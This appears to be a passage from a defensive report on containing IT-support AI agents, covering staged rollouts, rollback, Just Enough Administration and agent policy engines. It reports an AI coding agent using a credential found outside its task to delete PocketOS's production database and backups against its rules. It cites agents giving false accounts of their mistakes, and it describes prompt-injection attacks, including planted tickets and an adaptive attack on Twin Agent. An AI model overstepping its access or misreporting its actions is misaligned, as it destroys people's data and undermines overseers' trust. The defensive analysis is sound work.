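Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor software in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released the pattern files without these precautions so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. After the outage, CrowdStrike began to send each new pattern to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each to look for problems. It also gave customers more control over when and where they receive the files.

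A company can use the same method for changes that an IT-support agent makes to many computers. In this hypothetical schedule, the company installs a new driver on 10,000 laptops in four groups. The last column shows the result if the driver stops every laptop it reaches and each takes half an hour to repair.

| Group | Laptops added | Total so far | Wait before next group | Repair work if all fail |
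|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| 2 | 200 | 220 | 6 hours | 110 hours |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,220 | 24 hours | 1,110 hours |
| 4 | 7,780 | 10,000 | None | 5,000 hours |

Each laptop restarts after it receives the driver and then reports to the console. If at least 95% of the laptops in the group have reported when the wait ends, the console moves on to the next group. Otherwise it halts the release and alerts a technician. If the driver crashed laptops the way CrowdStrike's file did, none of the first 20 would report, and the other 9,980 would never receive it.

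The check has to treat a missing response as a failure, because a laptop that can't start can't report that it has crashed. Counting error reports would be less reliable. Microsoft notes that it received crash reports from only some of the affected devices during the outage, because it collects just a sample, and only from customers who agree to share them.

A rarer fault could still go unnoticed. If the driver stopped one laptop in a hundred, about 99% of each group would still report, the release would continue, and about 100 of the company's laptops would stop working. Raising the threshold to 99.5% would probably catch this in the larger groups, but it would also halt many harmless releases because some people had switched off their laptops. CrowdStrike's own count of online sensors varies by more than 0.5% in a normal week. Including a mix of laptop models in the first group would also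 help, because 20 laptops won't reveal a fault that affects only a model missing from the group.

The full release takes at least 32 hours, which is a long wait for a fix to a flaw that attackers are already using. The company could shorten the waits for urgent fixes, but the first group should always have enough time to restart and report. As with emergency wipes, someone other than the agent should decide what is urgent, and the agent must not be able to change the groups, the waiting times or the threshold.

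Staged release is better at stopping accidents than attacks. CrowdStrike's file caused crashes as soon as the sensor used it, but a hijacker could choose a change that passes every health check and does nothing harmful until it has reached every laptop. A company therefore also needs limits on what the agent can install. It should apply the stages to every kind of change, including data files and settings, because CrowdStrike's faulty file went out by a route that bypassed its careful process for software.

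### When Windows will not start

Microsoft now has a feature that can repair some broken computers without a technician. Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* describes it as available on Windows 11 version 24H2 from build 26100.4700. The process has four steps, according to Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows*:

1. Windows fails to start several times in a row.
2. The computer opens its recovery environment, a small separate system for repairs, and connects to the internet by cable or a supported type of Wi-Fi.
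3. It searches Microsoft's recovery service for a fix.
4. If there is one, the computer applies it and restarts. If not, the user still has the older recovery tools.

This feature would suit an outage like CrowdStrike's, in which millions of computers had the same fault and one fix could have repaired most of them. It is less likely to help after a hijack, because it is for known, widespread problems, and a harmful change at a single company may be neither. Microsoft would first have to learn what the hijacker had done and then prepare a fix.

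Quick Machine Recovery is on by default for home users but off on Pro and Enterprise computers that an organisation manages, according to Pureinfotech's *How to enable Quick Machine Recovery to fix boot problems on Windows 11*. An IT department has to turn it on before anything goes wrong, and should check that its laptops can get online from the recovery environment. A hijacker with administrator rights might also disable or damage the recovery tools before breaking anything else, so a company needs a way to reinstall Windows that doesn't depend on anything stored on the laptop, although reinstalling won't bring back deleted files.

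A company can also use the number of laptops it can repair in a day to set its other limits. If 20 technicians can repair 320 laptops a day and the company can tolerate one day of disruption, no change should reach more than 320 laptops before it has passed a health check. The schedule above exceeds that limit, since its third group alone has 2,000 laptops. The company could split that group and the last one into smaller groups, which would slow the release, or find a faster way to repair laptops.

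## PocketOS, 2026: a database and its backups deleted in one call

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had hijacked it, so the case is evidence of the damage an agent can do with its rights, but not of what an attacker would choose to do. Rate caps and device groups limit how many targets an agent can hit, but here one request to one target did the damage. The size of the loss then depended on how well the data could be recovered.

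### Two accounts of one deletion

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published his account on X the next day under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He writes that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Deleting the volume required an API token, a secret that lets software give instructions to a service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task.

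Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes. The volume the agent deleted held the production database that PocketOS's customers relied on. Railway's API didn't require confirmation, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The volume's backups were stored on the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. The newest backup Crane could still restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the booking records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

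Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data and that Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

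Crane wrote that Railway's customers could not restrict tokens to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make this option obvious. A token restricted to the test environment would probably have prevented the deletion.

Crane thought the deletion had destroyed the backups, while Abdelwahab says it made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site, but he doesn't explain which copy the recovered data came from. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. When a company works out the most damage an agent could do, it shouldn't count on a backup that it doesn't know about and can't restore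 without help.

Some details come only from Crane, including the nine seconds, the task in the test environment and the token's original purpose. The information about offsite backups comes only from Railway. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

*Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a similar mistake made by a person eleven days earlier. While trying to fix a fault, the customer deleted the wrong production volume through the same API. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, whereas deletions made in the dashboard took effect after 48 hours. The weakness was therefore in the API, and a hurried technician could trigger it as easily as an AI agent.

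The token also shows that a list of an agent's assigned permissions can be misleading, because an agent can use any credential it can read. A company estimating the most damage an agent could do therefore also has to search the agent's computer for stored tokens and passwords. This matters more for an IT-support agent, because administrator rights let it open other people's files.

### What the "confession" can show

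After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. The agent listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. It also claimed to have guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

The agent's answer is reasonable evidence of its instructions, since Crane says the rules in it match Cursor's published rules and PocketOS's own. It therefore supports his argument that written rules don't enforce anything. But it is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. A language model answers such a question by generating new text from the conversation so far, and it is likely to produce an apology with a plausible cause, whether or not that cause is accurate. The agent's output from before the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane published only the deletion request.

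Other agents have given unreliable accounts of their own mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. One agent made up recovery steps. People tend to publish striking failures, so these shares may not apply to ordinary mistakes. But a company can't rely on an agent to report what it changed, especially after a hijack, when the attacker may control its answers, so recovery needs a log that the agent can't edit.

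ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, who found the agent's explanation revealing and called the incident an access control failure. He is right about the failure, but the token is enough evidence of it without the agent's explanation.

### How much a 48-hour delay helps

Railway then extended its dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to its API, according to its 1 May *Changelog #0288* (2026). According to a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway keeps the data during the delay but freezes the volume, and it emails the customer's administrators a link to cancel the deletion. Abdelwahab writes that Railway now delays deleting backups too.

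The delay doesn't stop an agent from causing an outage, because the database is unavailable as soon as the volume freezes. It changes the cost left after recovery:

- If the time to notice plus the time to cancel is less than 48 hours, the loss is the cost of the outage.
- Otherwise, the loss is the cost of the outage plus the value of the data.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have saved his data. A hijacker could delete data that people would take longer to miss. Suppose an agent deletes a company's archive at 17:00 on the Friday before a public holiday, and the staff return at 09:00 on Tuesday. They discover the deletion after 88 hours, 40 hours after the delay ended. A cautious bound on the damage would treat the archive as lost and count the delay as protection only for data whose absence would raise an alarm within two days.

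In the reports Zhong and colleagues studied, most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed later and 8% were still unaware of it. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, because people rarely report harm they haven't noticed.

Someone who checks may still not notice that a deletion is pending. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg (2026) complained in August 2026 that every attempt to delete a volume had failed. Railway's support bot answered that one of the attempts had worked and that the volume would stay in the list until the 48 hours were over. Another customer, egartei5, wrote in *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume* about accidentally deleting a database service, then reattaching its volume and getting the website working again. Railway was still due to erase the volume on 12 August. An alarm that only checked whether the website worked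 would have missed the pending deletion.

The warning also has to reach someone through a channel the agent can't interfere with, because an IT-support agent that manages mailboxes could delete the email containing the cancellation link.

A delay also offers no protection if an attacker can shorten it with the same token used to request the deletion. Railway's support bot told alfer-svg that the window "cannot be shortened", even by Railway's staff. If that is true, an attacker with a stolen token can't shorten it either.

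However, an agent can destroy data without deleting the volume. In *Production Data Loss*, the Railway customer muckenhammer-create (2026) reported replacing a production volume by accident. A reply on Railway's forum explained that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours, but that a wiped one had "no path forward". Railway's documentation page *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An agent could also overwrite every record with blanks, and Railway's delay on deletions would not apply. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 44% of harmful operations were overwrites and 39% were deletions.

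### Four ways to undo a change

Deferred deletion is one of four common ways to undo an agent's actions. Each can fail if the agent controls the means of recovery.

| Method | How it works | How it can fail after a hijack |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Preserves the state of a disk at one moment | The agent deletes the snapshot, or the disk that holds it |
| Deferred deletion | Keeps deleted data for a set time before erasing it | Nobody notices in time, or the agent shortens the wait or overwrites the data |
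| Locked backup | Keeps a separate copy that no administrator can delete before a set date | The last undamaged copy expires before anyone notices |
| Recorded inverse operation | Stores a way to reverse each change | The change has no inverse, or the agent alters the record |

Snapshots are fast because the system doesn't copy the whole disk. It keeps the old version of each piece of data that changes and shares the rest with the live disk, so a snapshot on the same disk is a poor backup. Railway tells its database customers that its volume backups "protect against data mistakes, not against deleting the volume itself", and recommends separate exports to guard against deletion.

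According to Google Cloud's *About backups*, its storage service NetApp Volumes keeps backups in a vault independent of the original volume, so they survive if someone deletes the volume. Users with the right permissions can still delete the backups. Google Cloud has a feature to prevent this, but customers have to ask its sales team for access.

Backups need to stay locked for longer than damage could go unnoticed. Railway's backups aren't locked, but their schedule shows why the length matters. Railway keeps daily copies for 6 days and weekly ones for 27. If an agent starts corrupting records and staff notice ten days later, every undamaged daily copy will have expired. The newest undamaged weekly copy could be 17 days old, and restoring it would lose any legitimate changes made since. Longer locks use more storage, and they may prevent a company from erasing personal data when it needs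 to.

Recorded inverse operations, also called compensating actions, are useful for cloud services that customers can't snapshot. If an agent adds an employee to a group and then gives the group access to a folder, the recovery software removes the group's access and then takes the employee out of the group. It works backwards because later changes may depend on earlier ones.

The recovery software also needs rights of its own. Disabling a hijacked agent's account stops the attack, but also any inverse operations that run under that account. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found no benchmark that tests rollback after the original permission has lapsed. A company can avoid the problem by running recovery under a separate account that the agent can't use.

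### Systems that roll back agents' actions

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for giving AI agents an undo function in *GoEX*. They argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so an agent could act first if its user could undo the result. For irreversible actions, they proposed limiting the agent's access in advance.

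GoEX has two ways to undo a change. In the first, a language model writes the inverse operation along with the original one, and can test both on a small imitation of the database or a copy of the files. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no guarantee. A hijacked model could also write an inverse that does more damage. The second uses version control for files, and for databases it leaves a change uncommitted until the user accepts it. This is more reliable, but other users may have to wait for the change to finish. The paper describes a working design but doesn't measure how often recovery succeeds.

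Later systems automated the decision to roll back. STRATUS (2025) is a group of agents that repair cloud services. According to *POLAR* (2026), it keeps a stack of the actions it has taken and a score for the severity of the fault, which it uses to decide whether to keep or reverse a repair. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS succeeded at fixing faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier repair agents. This result doesn't measure how reliably it could reverse an attack.

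*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a simpler system that copies the project folder before any command that might change it and restores the copy if the command reports an error. This worked in all 20 tests of failed changes. Copying added about 1.8 seconds to a software installation that normally took 4.7 seconds. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but those timings imply about 39%. More seriously, the system deletes the copy whenever a command reports success, so it would not have reversed the PocketOS deletion, which did exactly what the agent requested.

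Zhong and colleagues' system, YoloFS, instead keeps an agent's file changes separate until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed, so that the agent can reverse unexpected effects. Agents corrected the damage in eight of 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects. The changes in the other three seemed to fit the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it. A hijacked agent wouldn't correct its own damage, so a company could rely only on the user's review. The company would also have to stop an agent with root access from disabling the file system that holds the changes.

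*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that covers most kinds of change, a prototype that handles both a local computer and a remote database. It combines snapshots of an agent's files and running programs with recorded operations that undo changes to the database. It rejects any remote request that it can't make reversible. The prototype added 1% to the time taken by nine system-administration tasks, less than 3% to 16 software-configuration tasks and 3% to 50 database tasks.

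These low overheads suggest that speed isn't a good reason to skip rollback. But the tests replayed recorded actions and measured time, not recovery from an attack. Planarian's remote recovery so far covers only SQL databases, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. That assumption fails for a company-wide account system, where undoing an agent's change could overwrite someone else's later one. Planarian also requires the agent to run its local tools inside a sandbox (an isolated environment), but an IT-support agent has to change the laptop itself.

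There is little other evidence. The survey *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered, and none reported how often agents recovered from corrupted stored information or what resources recovery took.

### One repair ticket with rollback

Suppose an employee reports that her laptop can't open the company's internal website. The cause is an outdated line in the hosts file, a system file that can override the address of a website, together with a wrong proxy setting, which controls how the laptop reaches the network. A broker could handle the repair as follows:

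1. The broker takes a snapshot of the laptop's disk. It also saves the original hosts file and proxy setting on another system, where the agent can't change them.
2. The agent asks the broker to remove the outdated line, and the broker edits the file.
3. The agent asks for the company's standard proxy setting, and the broker applies it.
4. The broker restarts the laptop's network connection. It checks that the internal website opens, that the laptop can still reach the management console and that the security software is running.
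5. The broker compares the file and the setting with the saved originals. If the tests pass and nothing else has changed, it keeps the repair. Otherwise it restores the setting and then the file, and passes the ticket to a technician.

The comparison in the last step is needed because the tests could miss an attack. A hijacked agent might ask for an extra line in the hosts file that points the company's payroll site to a false address. The internal website would still open, but the comparison would reveal the extra line.

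The broker should normally restore only the file and the setting, because restoring the whole disk at 15:00 after a 10:00 repair would erase five hours of the employee's work. The full snapshot is for worse damage, and the company could keep it for a week in case a problem appears later. Restoring it might require a tool outside Windows, as repairs did after the CrowdStrike outage.

If rollback added 3% to the repair time, as in Planarian's database tests, an eleven-minute repair like Atomicwork's printer ticket would take about 20 seconds longer. The delay on a Windows laptop could be quite different.

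### What rollback cannot reach

Rollback does nothing about data that an attacker has copied. Secret leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues studied.

Restoring data does not replace exposed passwords and tokens, so staff need to do that separately. Recovering the PocketOS database, for example, did not cancel the token the agent had used. A rollback can even weaken security by restoring an old password or an account that the company had closed for security reasons, so staff need to check passwords and accounts again afterward.

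Messages are also hard to take back. Patil and colleagues give email as an example of an action with no real undo, because the recipient may already have read it. An IT-support agent could send thousands of employees a false instruction to reset their passwords on an attacker's website. A correction would help only those who hadn't yet followed the instruction. The company could hold bulk messages for ten minutes before sending them, similar to deferred deletion, but someone would need to check the queue.

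Outside systems may keep changes that are missing from a restored backup. When PocketOS temporarily went back to its three-month-old backup, some newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

A restored agent can also repeat an action. If it orders a replacement laptop and the company then restores the agent's files to an earlier point, it may find no record of the order and place another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends checking with the outside service before retrying a request whose result is uncertain. The agent's software could send the supplier the same reference number each time it attempts an order, so that the supplier can recognise a duplicate. This prevents an accidental second order, but a hijacker could use a new number.

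## Just Enough Administration and agent policy engines: a fixed list of permitted operations

The broker in the last example could repair the hosts file and the proxy setting because somebody had written those two repairs in advance. An administrator shell is a command line that runs whatever command the agent writes, with full rights. When an agent uses a broker instead, it sends only the name of an operation and perhaps a value or two. If the request matches an entry on the broker's list, the broker runs its own prepared code. A hijacker can then choose among the listed operations but can't add to them.

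Microsoft's Just Enough Administration (JEA) has offered a way to build such brokers on Windows for about ten years. It works through PowerShell, Microsoft's system for managing computers with typed commands and scripts. According to Microsoft's *Just Enough Administration* (2016), JEA can cover anything that PowerShell can manage.

### How Just Enough Administration works

Microsoft explains JEA using the example of a company's DNS server, which translates computer names into network addresses. Companies often run this server on the same machine as the system that controls everyone's accounts. To restart the DNS server, the staff who maintain it need administrator rights on that machine, which also give them control of every account. JEA lets them restart the server without the other powers. An IT-support agent that restarts the print service on a laptop presents the same problem, because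 the task requires administrator rights that allow much more than the restart.

The agent's software logs in as an ordinary user and opens a restricted session on the computer. A configuration file sets which user groups may connect and which roles they receive. Microsoft's *Using JEA* shows that a program can open such a session as easily as a person can.

A role file then lists the commands that each role may run. JEA blocks anything that the files don't explicitly allow, according to Microsoft's *Define role capabilities for a JEA endpoint*. The role file can also limit the values a user can give a command. In one example from Microsoft's *JEA Role Capabilities*, a user can restart only two services, the DNS server and the print spooler. That permission would have been enough for Atomicwork's printer ticket. A role can also limit what a user can read. In an example from Microsoft (2015),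 a user can look up any account but see only four facts about it, such as whether it is locked.

The permitted commands still need administrator rights, which the agent's own account lacks. JEA can run them under a virtual account, a temporary account that Windows destroys when the session ends, so an intruder has no lasting password to steal. During the session, though, the account belongs to the computer's administrators group and, on the servers that control a company's accounts, to the group that administers the whole network, according to Microsoft's *Create a session configuration file to register a JEA endpoint*.

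A virtual account normally has no rights over network resources on other computers, according to *Swimming in the Deep End* by the security firm VerSprite. For tasks that involve other machines, Microsoft's *Delegate AD FS PowerShell commandlet access to nonadmin users* describes how to set up a separate service account with a network identity, which help-desk staff can use only through delegated commands.

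JEA also keeps a transcript of every command a user runs. After a suspected hijack, technicians can compare the transcript with the agent's account of what it did. The company should copy transcripts to another system as they are written, because the temporary account has the rights to alter files on the laptop.

JEA meets the definition of an enforcement point only if the agent has no other route to administrator rights. An agent that can also use live response, for example, can bypass the role file. The agent must also be unable to edit the role file, either from its own account or through a permitted command. Microsoft warns that an untrusted user who can change role files can easily gain more rights.

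Edits to a role file take effect only in new sessions. If a security team removes a dangerous command during an attack, it also has to close the agent's open sessions, or the agent can keep running the command in them.

### Permitted commands that do more than intended

Most of the risk in JEA comes from which commands people put on the list. Microsoft warns against allowing commands that add users to the administrators' group, start arbitrary programs, create services or schedule tasks. An agent with any one of these can bypass the rest of the list and regain full administrator access.

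Outside programs are harder to restrict than PowerShell's own commands, because many of them can both display a setting and change it. In Microsoft's example, a company lets a file-server administrator use a standard Windows program to view shared folders, but that person can also use the program to become a full administrator. Microsoft instead recommends a PowerShell command that only lists the folders.

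Loose patterns cause similar mistakes. A role that allows every command whose name begins with a certain word may also allow a dangerous one. If a role restricts a parameter with both a list of allowed values and a pattern, JEA ignores the list and applies the pattern.

Companies can write their own functions for complicated repairs, but the code inside a function runs without JEA's restrictions. It can reach the file system and use commands that the role file doesn't list. Microsoft therefore advises against passing a user's input directly to a command that runs text as code. This matters more with an AI agent, because a hijacker may have chosen every character of that input. However, an ordinary function, unlike a language model, can reliably treat a printer's name as only a name.

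Roles that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. When a user has several roles, JEA tries to grant the most permissive combination. If one role restricts a command to two services and another allows it without restriction, the user can apply it to any service. Microsoft describes a worse case in which one role allows a command for deleting items and another gives access to the file system. A user with both might be able to delete any file on the computer. A company should therefore check the combined permissions of the agent's actual account by opening a session and listing the available commands.

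### Five operations for a help desk

Suppose the company with 10,000 laptops places a central broker between its agent and the JEA sessions, which the agent's account can't open itself. The broker has to be central because the hourly caps apply to the whole company, and a session on one laptop can't track what happens on the others.

For each request, the broker uses the login system to identify who opened the ticket and the company's equipment records to identify that person's laptop. The agent can't choose a different laptop or account. The operations and numbers in the table are hypothetical.

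| Operation | What the agent may choose | What the broker checks | Cap in any hour | Worst result if the controller is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the print service | Nothing | The service has not restarted in the past ten minutes | 60 laptops | 60 people an hour have their printing interrupted |
| Install a driver | One name from a list of approved drivers | The laptop has the matching hardware, and the file is identical to the approved copy | 10 laptops | Ten laptops an hour fail to start, if an approved driver has a hidden fault |
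| Unlock an account | Nothing | The account does not belong to an administrator or an approver | 20 accounts | Someone guessing passwords gets more guesses at 20 accounts an hour |
| Restore the standard proxy setting | Nothing | The broker supplies the value itself and saves the old one | 30 laptops | 30 laptops an hour lose a connection that needed a different setting |
| Delete temporary files | One of two listed folders | The files are over 30 days old, and the folder does not lead elsewhere | 20 laptops | People lose old files that they had kept there, on 20 laptops an hour |

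The driver operation could do the most damage. The approved list and the file check block a driver the hijacker supplies, but not a faulty one the company has approved, as in the CrowdStrike outage. If the security team needs 30 minutes to stop the agent, the hijacker could use the whole hour's allowance at once and ruin ten laptops, which would cost $5,000 at the earlier figure of $500 each. A hijacker with one live response account could ruin 75 in the same time. With the hourly limit, even an attack that nobody noticed for a day could ruin only about 240 laptops, fewer than the 320 that the 20 technicians in the earlier example can repair in a day.

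These figures assume every request needs a real ticket. A single planted ticket would then give the hijacker one laptop, and reaching the cap would take ten tickets from ten employees. But if the agent can open tickets in other people's names, it can choose its targets again, so the broker should reject tickets the agent created.

It also matters who supplies each value. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of CaMeL, a design in which one model decides the sequence of tool calls before any model reads untrusted text. A homeowner asked the system to read a message containing his daughter's ID and give her access to the front door. The attacker had added a different ID to the message, and the system gave the attacker access while following its plan exactly. Similarly, a help-desk broker that took the account name from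 the agent could unlock the wrong account with a permitted operation.

### Policy engines for AI agents

JEA was designed for human administrators and checks each command separately. Researchers have since built policy engines for AI agents, which check tool calls similarly but can change the rules between tasks or take account of what the agent has read.

*Progent* (2025) describes a policy engine that developers can add to an existing agent by wrapping each of its tools. Before a tool runs, the engine checks the call against rules that allow or forbid it under stated conditions. For example, a help desk might let the agent install a driver only if the driver's name is on a list. A rule can also specify what happens after a refusal, such as passing the ticket to a technician.

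People can write Progent's rules by hand, or a language model can write them for each request. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct rules, and that writing them by hand is error-prone. Progent's tools catch some errors, including overlapping conditions. Progent checks only tool calls, so a hijacked agent could still send an employee a misleading reply.

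The protection an engine gives also depends on where it runs. A wrapper inside the agent's software can stop a model that has obeyed planted text. It offers much less protection against a malicious update like the one to Amazon Q, because whoever can change the agent's software may also be able to remove the wrapper. Progent can instead run as a separate proxy, but the proxy would need to be somewhere the agent's account couldn't modify it. JEA's checks already run outside the agent's software.

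Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control: the system enforces rules that the programs under it cannot override. SEAgent keeps a map of how information has moved between users, agents, tools and databases during a task. Each tool has labels that describe, for example, whether it reads or changes something, how sensitive the operation is and whether its results can be trusted. Before each tool call, SEAgent compares the map with its rules.

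A rule has three lines. One of SEAgent's rules against planted instructions says, in plain words:

- **Goal:** refuse the action.
- **Path:** information has passed from tool A, possibly through other steps, to tool B.
- **Rule:** tool A returned unchecked text from outside, and tool B changes or runs something of moderate or high sensitivity.

The goal can also be to allow the action or ask the user. Developers or users write the rules. In the tests, a language model suggested the labels and people corrected them.

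Such a rule might have stopped Costello's planted ticket on ServiceNow, in which one agent recruited another, because the path can run through several agents. But help-desk tickets are unchecked text, so a strict label would block most repairs that follow from reading one. Labeling the tickets as trusted would allow those repairs, but it would also allow the attack.

SEAgent had the same difficulty in Ji and colleagues' tests, where it wrongly blocked two legitimate tasks after an agent consulted Wikipedia. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to prevent this. However, anyone can edit Wikipedia, including attackers, so the label would fix the error by removing protection against what they write there.

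SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule, whereas JEA refuses any command that isn't on its list. A forgotten operation therefore blocks a repair under JEA but may let an attack through under SEAgent. SEAgent's users can also choose to allow a blocked pattern permanently, so one careless answer could affect every later ticket. A company using SEAgent for a help desk would be safer if it added a final rule refusing everything else.

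### Keeping tickets away from the privileged agent

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the work between two agents. The Explore Agent reads untrusted text but can't perform privileged actions, which are left to a Safe Agent that never sees that text. At each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a short hint about what to do next, limited to 100 or 200 characters in the main tests.

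A hint can be this short because the Explore Agent sees everything the Safe Agent has done so far and only has to add what is missing. The length limit is also the main defence. Hu and colleagues observe that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long texts, which don't fit in a short hint. A detector then blocks hints that look like attacks.

On a help desk, the Explore Agent would read the ticket and might write "Print spooler may be stopped; check service." The Safe Agent would then check the laptop and ask the broker for a restart. Diagnostic results would need to be handled as carefully as the ticket. In Hu and colleagues' software tests, the Safe Agent read the output of its own commands directly, but the planted instructions were only in the bug reports.

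### What the tests found

The table compares each system with the same kind of agent without the defence. AgentDojo is a benchmark of tasks such as banking and office work, with instructions planted in the tools' output. API-Bank tests tool use without attacks.

| Test | Defence | Attack success, without and with | Tasks done correctly, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | SEAgent | 39.1% and 0% | – |
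| API-Bank | SEAgent | – | 73.0% and 68.3% |
| AgentDojo | Twin Agent | 41.5% and 0.1% | 61.9% and 62.9% |
| Software repair with planted bug reports | Twin Agent | 97.0% and 0% | 61.2% and 62.5% |
| Customer-records and finance tasks | Twin Agent | 26.7% and 3.3% | 96.7% and 93.3% |

The zeros for SEAgent show that its rules worked against the kinds of attack they were written for, with labels that people had checked, but not what would happen if a label were wrong. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks that pass from one agent to another, so they tested those only through a worked example.

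SEAgent's average loss on API-Bank is small, but correctness fell from 74% to 50% on tasks that needed two tools. On tasks that needed three or more, SEAgent did better than the undefended agent, so the pattern may partly be chance. A help desk should still test this on its own tickets, because a diagnosis followed by a repair already takes two tools.

The rule check took about 3 to 6 milliseconds, measured on tasks where the researchers had switched enforcement off. SEAgent's memory component, which chooses what to carry over from earlier requests, increased the time for a single-tool task from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds, a delay that hardly matters on an eleven-minute ticket.

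With Twin Agent, the share of AgentDojo's tasks completed in the chat program Slack fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, although the share rose in the other three groups of tasks. In the software tests, when Hu and colleagues allowed no communication between the two agents, no attack succeeded, but the agents didn't complete any tasks either. With 100-character hints, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as an ordinary agent.

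Hu and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for Twin Agent. They searched for short hints that might persuade the Safe Agent to do harm, then planted text that made the Explore Agent copy one of these hints every time. The detector let at least one malicious hint through in 57 of 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of the 232 (4.7%).

When Hu and colleagues repeated those 11 tasks five times each, the attack never succeeded. This suggests that the outcome depended more on chance than on any weakness in the particular tasks, so an attacker who can keep trying might eventually succeed. They state that Twin Agent offers no formal guarantees and that stronger attacks might defeat it. A company should therefore use it to make a hijack less likely, and still give the Safe Agent a broker instead of a shell.

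A false diagnosis might also fit into 100 characters. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, a made-up explanation of a fault worked where direct orders failed. Hu and colleagues tried to make the Safe Agent write or delete a file, which is easier to recognise as unrelated to the task than a plausible but wrong repair.

### When a model writes the rules

Letting a model write the rules for each ticket saves work, but an attacker may be able to hijack that model. After a tool call, Progent can use a model to judge whether the result justifies changing the restrictions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that hostile text in the result could lead the model to loosen them. A help desk is exposed even before the first tool call, because the model would base the initial rules on a ticket that an attacker may have written.

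Christodorescu and colleagues describe why this is hard to avoid. A user might ask an agent to comment on a bug report and then to summarise it. The second task needs different permissions. The system could erase everything the agent has read before working out the new permissions, which is safe but loses useful information. Otherwise it has to work them out while untrusted text is still present.

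A company can avoid the worst outcome by letting the model remove permissions but never add them:

permitted operations = operations on the fixed list ∩ operations the model allows for this ticket

The symbol ∩ means that an operation must appear in both sets. For a printer ticket, the model might allow only the print-service restart. If an attacker hijacks the model, the model may allow all five operations in the earlier table, but no others. The maximum damage therefore depends on the fixed list, and the model can only make a typical attack less harmful. The model will sometimes remove an operation that the repair needs, and a technician then has to take the ticket.

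A model can still help draft the fixed list, for example by sorting a year of old tickets into common repairs. People should review the draft before using it, since some of those tickets may also contain planted text.

### When safe operations combine

Operations need to be checked in combination as well as separately. Suppose a company permits two operations for diagnosing problems, one that turns on detailed logging for a program and another that copies the program's log into the ticket. If the detailed log records passwords, using both operations could reveal them to everyone who can read the ticket.

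Reviewers can look for such combinations while the list is short. Five operations make 20 ordered pairs, which someone could check in an afternoon, but fifty make 2,450, and longer sequences add many more. A company with a long list could instead sort its operations by effect and keep those that reveal secrets out of any role that can also send information elsewhere.

A rule like SEAgent's could also forbid the copying step after the logging step. However, SEAgent clears its map after each request and rebuilds only the parts connected to information it retrieves from memory. If an attacker used one ticket to turn on logging and another to copy the log, the map for the second ticket might not include the logging step. The broker can close this gap by keeping a record for each laptop and turning off detailed logging when a ticket closes.

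The caps also have to cover combinations of operations. A hijacker could use all five operations in the earlier table during the same hour, so the company should add up the losses they could cause together and might set an overall limit on changes to any one laptop.

### When nobody listed the repair

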